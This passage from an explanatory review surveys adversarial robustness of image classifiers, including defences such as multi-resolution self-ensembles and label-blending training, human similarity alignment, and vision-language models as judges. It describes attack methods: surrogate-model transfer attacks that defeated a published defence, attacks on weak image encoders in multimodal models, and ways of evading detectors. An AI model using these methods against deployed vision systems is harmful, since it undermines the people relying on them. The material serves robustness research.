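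Some evidence supports this benefit when the kind of picture changes. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) reports significant advantages on realistic tests of such changes, although classifiers based on diffusion models are still far too slow to be practical. In *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025), a diffusion-based classifier recognised sketches better than all but one of the ordinary classifiers. Two other types of generative classifier did not share this advantage, so the paper attributes it to training on noise removal rather than to modelling each category.

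*Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) trained small classifiers on features taken from diffusion models and reported meaningful robustness to attacks without full adversarial training. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) repeated the test with attacks that average over the model's randomness, and the robustness fell substantially. Competitive models on RobustBench still rely on adversarial training.

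Even a perfect model of natural images would not solve the problem. In the artificial task with 10,000 pixels, which average 0.03 or −0.03 depending on the category, the exact probabilities are known, and they give

log p(x | +1) − log p(x | −1) = 0.06 × (sum of the pixels)

For a typical picture from the first category, the sum is 300 and the difference is 18, so the odds are about 66 million to 1 in favour of the correct category. An attacker who lowers every pixel by 0.06 changes the sum to −300, and the same formula then gives odds of about 66 million to 1 in favour of the other category. Both calculations are statistically correct, so if people still assign the altered picture to the first category, they are using a standard that the model does not contain.

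### Several resolutions at once

Fine detail can be real signal, but a defence can require it to agree with coarse detail. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) gave a network copies of each CIFAR picture at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, with random noise and small shifts. They did this partly to imitate the eye, which moves constantly and sees less sharply away from the centre of gaze.

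The defence also uses the network's intermediate layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had noticed that when an attack makes the final layer classify a dog as a car, the features in earlier layers remain mostly those of a dog. They attached a small classifier to each of many layers and combined the scores with a rule called CrossMax. The rule adjusts the scores so that no layer or category can dominate, then takes a score below the top one for each category, such as the third highest, instead of the average. An attacker therefore has to fool several layers.

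They reported that, without adversarial training, their model reached about 72% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 categories. Pictures optimised to raise the model's score for a category came to look like that category to people. This seemed to support their hypothesis that a model is robust if attacks on it usually make sense to people.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the public version of the defence and found that CrossMax and the random noise were hiding the useful gradients. They attacked a copy that averaged the layers' scores instead, then used the resulting pictures against the real defence. With further standard improvements to the attack, this reduced accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100, using 100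 test pictures from each.

Those are corrected figures. The first version of the study put accuracy near zero because of a programming error. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) explains that each of up to 20 rounds started from the previous round's picture and added up to 8 levels, so the total change could reach 160 levels out of 255. With the proper limit, Fort measured accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version that used all 54 layers, but called this result preliminary.

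Fort also questions whether every successful attack is an error. At a 2024 lecture, Fort showed the audience two pictures attacked within the 8-level limit and asked them to choose from a short list of categories. Most people called an altered house a road and an altered sea a mountain, as the model had. Two selected pictures and a forced choice can't show how common this is. When Zhang and colleagues looked at their own successful attacks, some but not all of the perturbations made sense to them. Bartoldson and colleagues studied a different model and found that about 28% of the attacked pictures it got wrong were invalid. Even if the share were similar here, most of the failures would still be errors.

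The hypothesis has not held up well. This defence produces changes that people can interpret but is not very robust, and Zhang and colleagues mention that the same is true of an earlier defence, ME-Net.

### Letting the label change during training

Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, give the example of a frog that looks partly like a deer after changes of 16 levels but is still labelled "frog" in standard adversarial training. When they doubled the largest change allowed in training from 8 to 16 levels, one standard method's accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures fell from 81.12% to 64.93%.

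Their alternative treats changes of up to 12 levels as harmless. Between 12 and 16 levels, training alternates between two kinds of attack. One includes a penalty, based on a measure of visual similarity called LPIPS, for changing how the picture looks. The model learns to keep its original answer for these pictures. The other attack has no such penalty, so it may alter the category, and the model learns a blended answer:

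target = α · f(x) + (1 − α) · f(x + δ)

Here f(x) is the model's output for the original image and f(x + δ) is its output for a version with a perturbation at least as large. Suppose α is 0.8, and the model's output is 90% "frog" and 5% "deer" for the original frog, and 30% "frog" and 60% "deer" for the altered version. The target is then 78% "frog" and 16% "deer". This target still strongly favors "frog", but training no longer pushes the model to ignore the deer.

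On CIFAR-10, the new method scored 58.04% under AutoAttack at 8 levels, compared with 56.17% for a strong existing method. At 16 levels, against attacks that rarely change what people see, it scored 35.31%, compared with 30.87%. Accuracy on ordinary pictures was nearly the same. Blending the labels accounts for only part of the improvement. When the researchers used only the original labels and changed nothing else, a smaller network lost about one point both on ordinary pictures and under attack at 8 levels.

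No person labelled the attacked pictures, so Addepalli and colleagues use the model's own answer instead, reasoning that large perturbations made with robust models tend to look like the new category. Gaziv and colleagues later confirmed with people that they often do. But when the model responds to a pattern that means nothing to people, the blended target reinforces the mistake.

There is also no single perturbation budget at which people change their answer. Addepalli and colleagues found that large perturbations often left high-contrast objects recognisable but changed the category of low-contrast ones. A picture of a white dog on snow, for example, probably needs a smaller budget than one of a black dog on snow.

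### Learning from people's sense of similarity

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, used a dataset of human judgements about 1,854 objects, with one picture of each. People saw three pictures at a time and chose the odd one out. The researchers took the list of numbers x that an existing vision model produces for each picture and fitted a transformation, Wx + b, so that the two pictures people judged most alike in each set of three would also have the most similar transformed lists.

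The adjusted model, called the teacher, chose the same odd one out as people 61.7% of the time on new triplets. Because people often disagree with one another, the most any model could achieve was about 66.7%. The researchers then used the teacher to label as many triplets of ImageNet photographs as they wanted, and retrained other models on those labels.

Before this retraining, one standard network placed lizards near plants and fruits with similar textures, colours or backgrounds, but afterwards it placed them near other animals. The researchers tested the models on new judgements from 473 people. For triplets from broadly different categories, the original models agreed with the majority 36% to 57% of the time, where guessing would give 33%. The retrained models agreed 66% to 69% of the time, while a single person agreed with the majority of the others 62% of the time.

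Retraining also raised accuracy by up to 9.5 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that models often get wrong. This shows that human judgements can improve a model on pictures that people didn't judge. But the gain is not evidence about perturbations, because people judged clear photographs of different objects. A network could reproduce all their choices and still shift its representation of a panda towards gibbons when someone adds a faint pattern. The teacher's extra triplets don't provide that evidence either, since they come from a network and contain no new human judgements.

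### How many judgements are needed

People cannot judge every possible triplet, even of clear photographs. The 1,854 objects form about 1.06 billion triplets, and the 1.2 million photographs in ImageNet form about 3 × 10¹⁷. Muttenthaler and colleagues avoided this problem by fitting a transformation that also applies to triplets nobody judged.

Human judgements are harder to collect for attacked pictures because the pictures are different for each model. Training a model on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures 200 times, with a new perturbation each time, produces 10 million attacked pictures. If five people each spent two seconds judging every picture, the judging would take about 28,000 hours of work and would have to be repeated for the next model. For this reason, Addepalli and colleagues used a substitute for human judgement.

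Measuring how often a defence fails takes much less labelling. If about 28% of a model's failures are invalid, a random sample of 1,000 failures, each reliably labelled by people, would give that share to within about 3 percentage points. Researchers could label this many failures for every serious robustness test, though that would not give them a training set.

The number of judgements needed also depends on how strongly people respond. A few viewers are enough if nearly all of them call an altered frog a deer. If a perturbation makes people choose one picture of a pair 52% of the time, as in the faintest condition Veerabadran and colleagues tested, it takes about 2,500 judgements of that pair to put the result two standard errors above 50%.

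Collecting more human judgements does not help when viewers are evenly split over a picture, or when the category is a disease that only a test can confirm. Muttenthaler and colleagues also warn that people's sense of similarity may differ between individuals and cultures. They add that it depends on context, which their models ignore, and that it contains mistakes that models should not copy.

### Vision-language models as judges

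A vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures in words, might supply the missing judgements cheaply, as GPT-4 did in part for Bartoldson and colleagues. Such models learn from far more than a list of labels, and have usually learned from text that gibbons have long arms and pandas have black patches round their eyes, which are the signs people would mention.

That knowledge helps only if accurate information about the picture reaches the part of the model that handles language. An image encoder first converts the picture into numbers, and an attacker can target the encoder. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) tested models that combine several encoders and found that the weakest one limited the robustness of the whole model, so adding a robust encoder does not make up for a fragile one.

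Asking a model more than one question about an image seems to help it resist adversarial perturbations. *PDA* (Xu, Luo and Liu, 2026) rephrases the question, breaks it into simpler ones and combines the answers, without retraining the model. For the panda, that might mean asking about the animal's colours and ear shape as well as its name. The method consistently improved accuracy under several kinds of attack in question answering, classification and captioning. This suggests that a perturbation that changes one answer often leaves enough information to answer other questions correctly. An attacker who expected the extra questions could try to change those answers too.

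A model may give a better answer without detecting that someone has altered the picture. According to *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026), a successful perturbation can still produce a confident answer and plausible matches between the picture and its descriptions. The paper therefore proposes a separate detector. A model such as CLIP scores how well a picture matches each of many descriptions, and the detector checks the whole set of scores for unusual patterns. The altered panda might match "gibbon" well but match descriptions of a gibbon's fur and limbs unusually badly. As with earlier detectors, the hard test is an attacker who tries to fool the model while also keeping the set of scores ordinary.

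These models are also imperfect substitutes for people on pictures that haven't been attacked. Muttenthaler and colleagues gave their similarity test to Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two Google models released in 2025. Both roughly matched or slightly beat the better standard vision models, but did clearly worse than the models retrained on human judgements. Newer models may do better.

A vision-language model that judges attacked pictures may also be wrong about them. An attack made for another classifier can transfer to the judge, and Fort and Lakshminarayanan deliberately built perturbations that transferred to large commercial models. If the classifier and the judge both label a picture "gibbon", it may now look like a gibbon to people, or the same perturbation may have fooled both models. Researchers would have to show at least some of those pictures to people to find out which.
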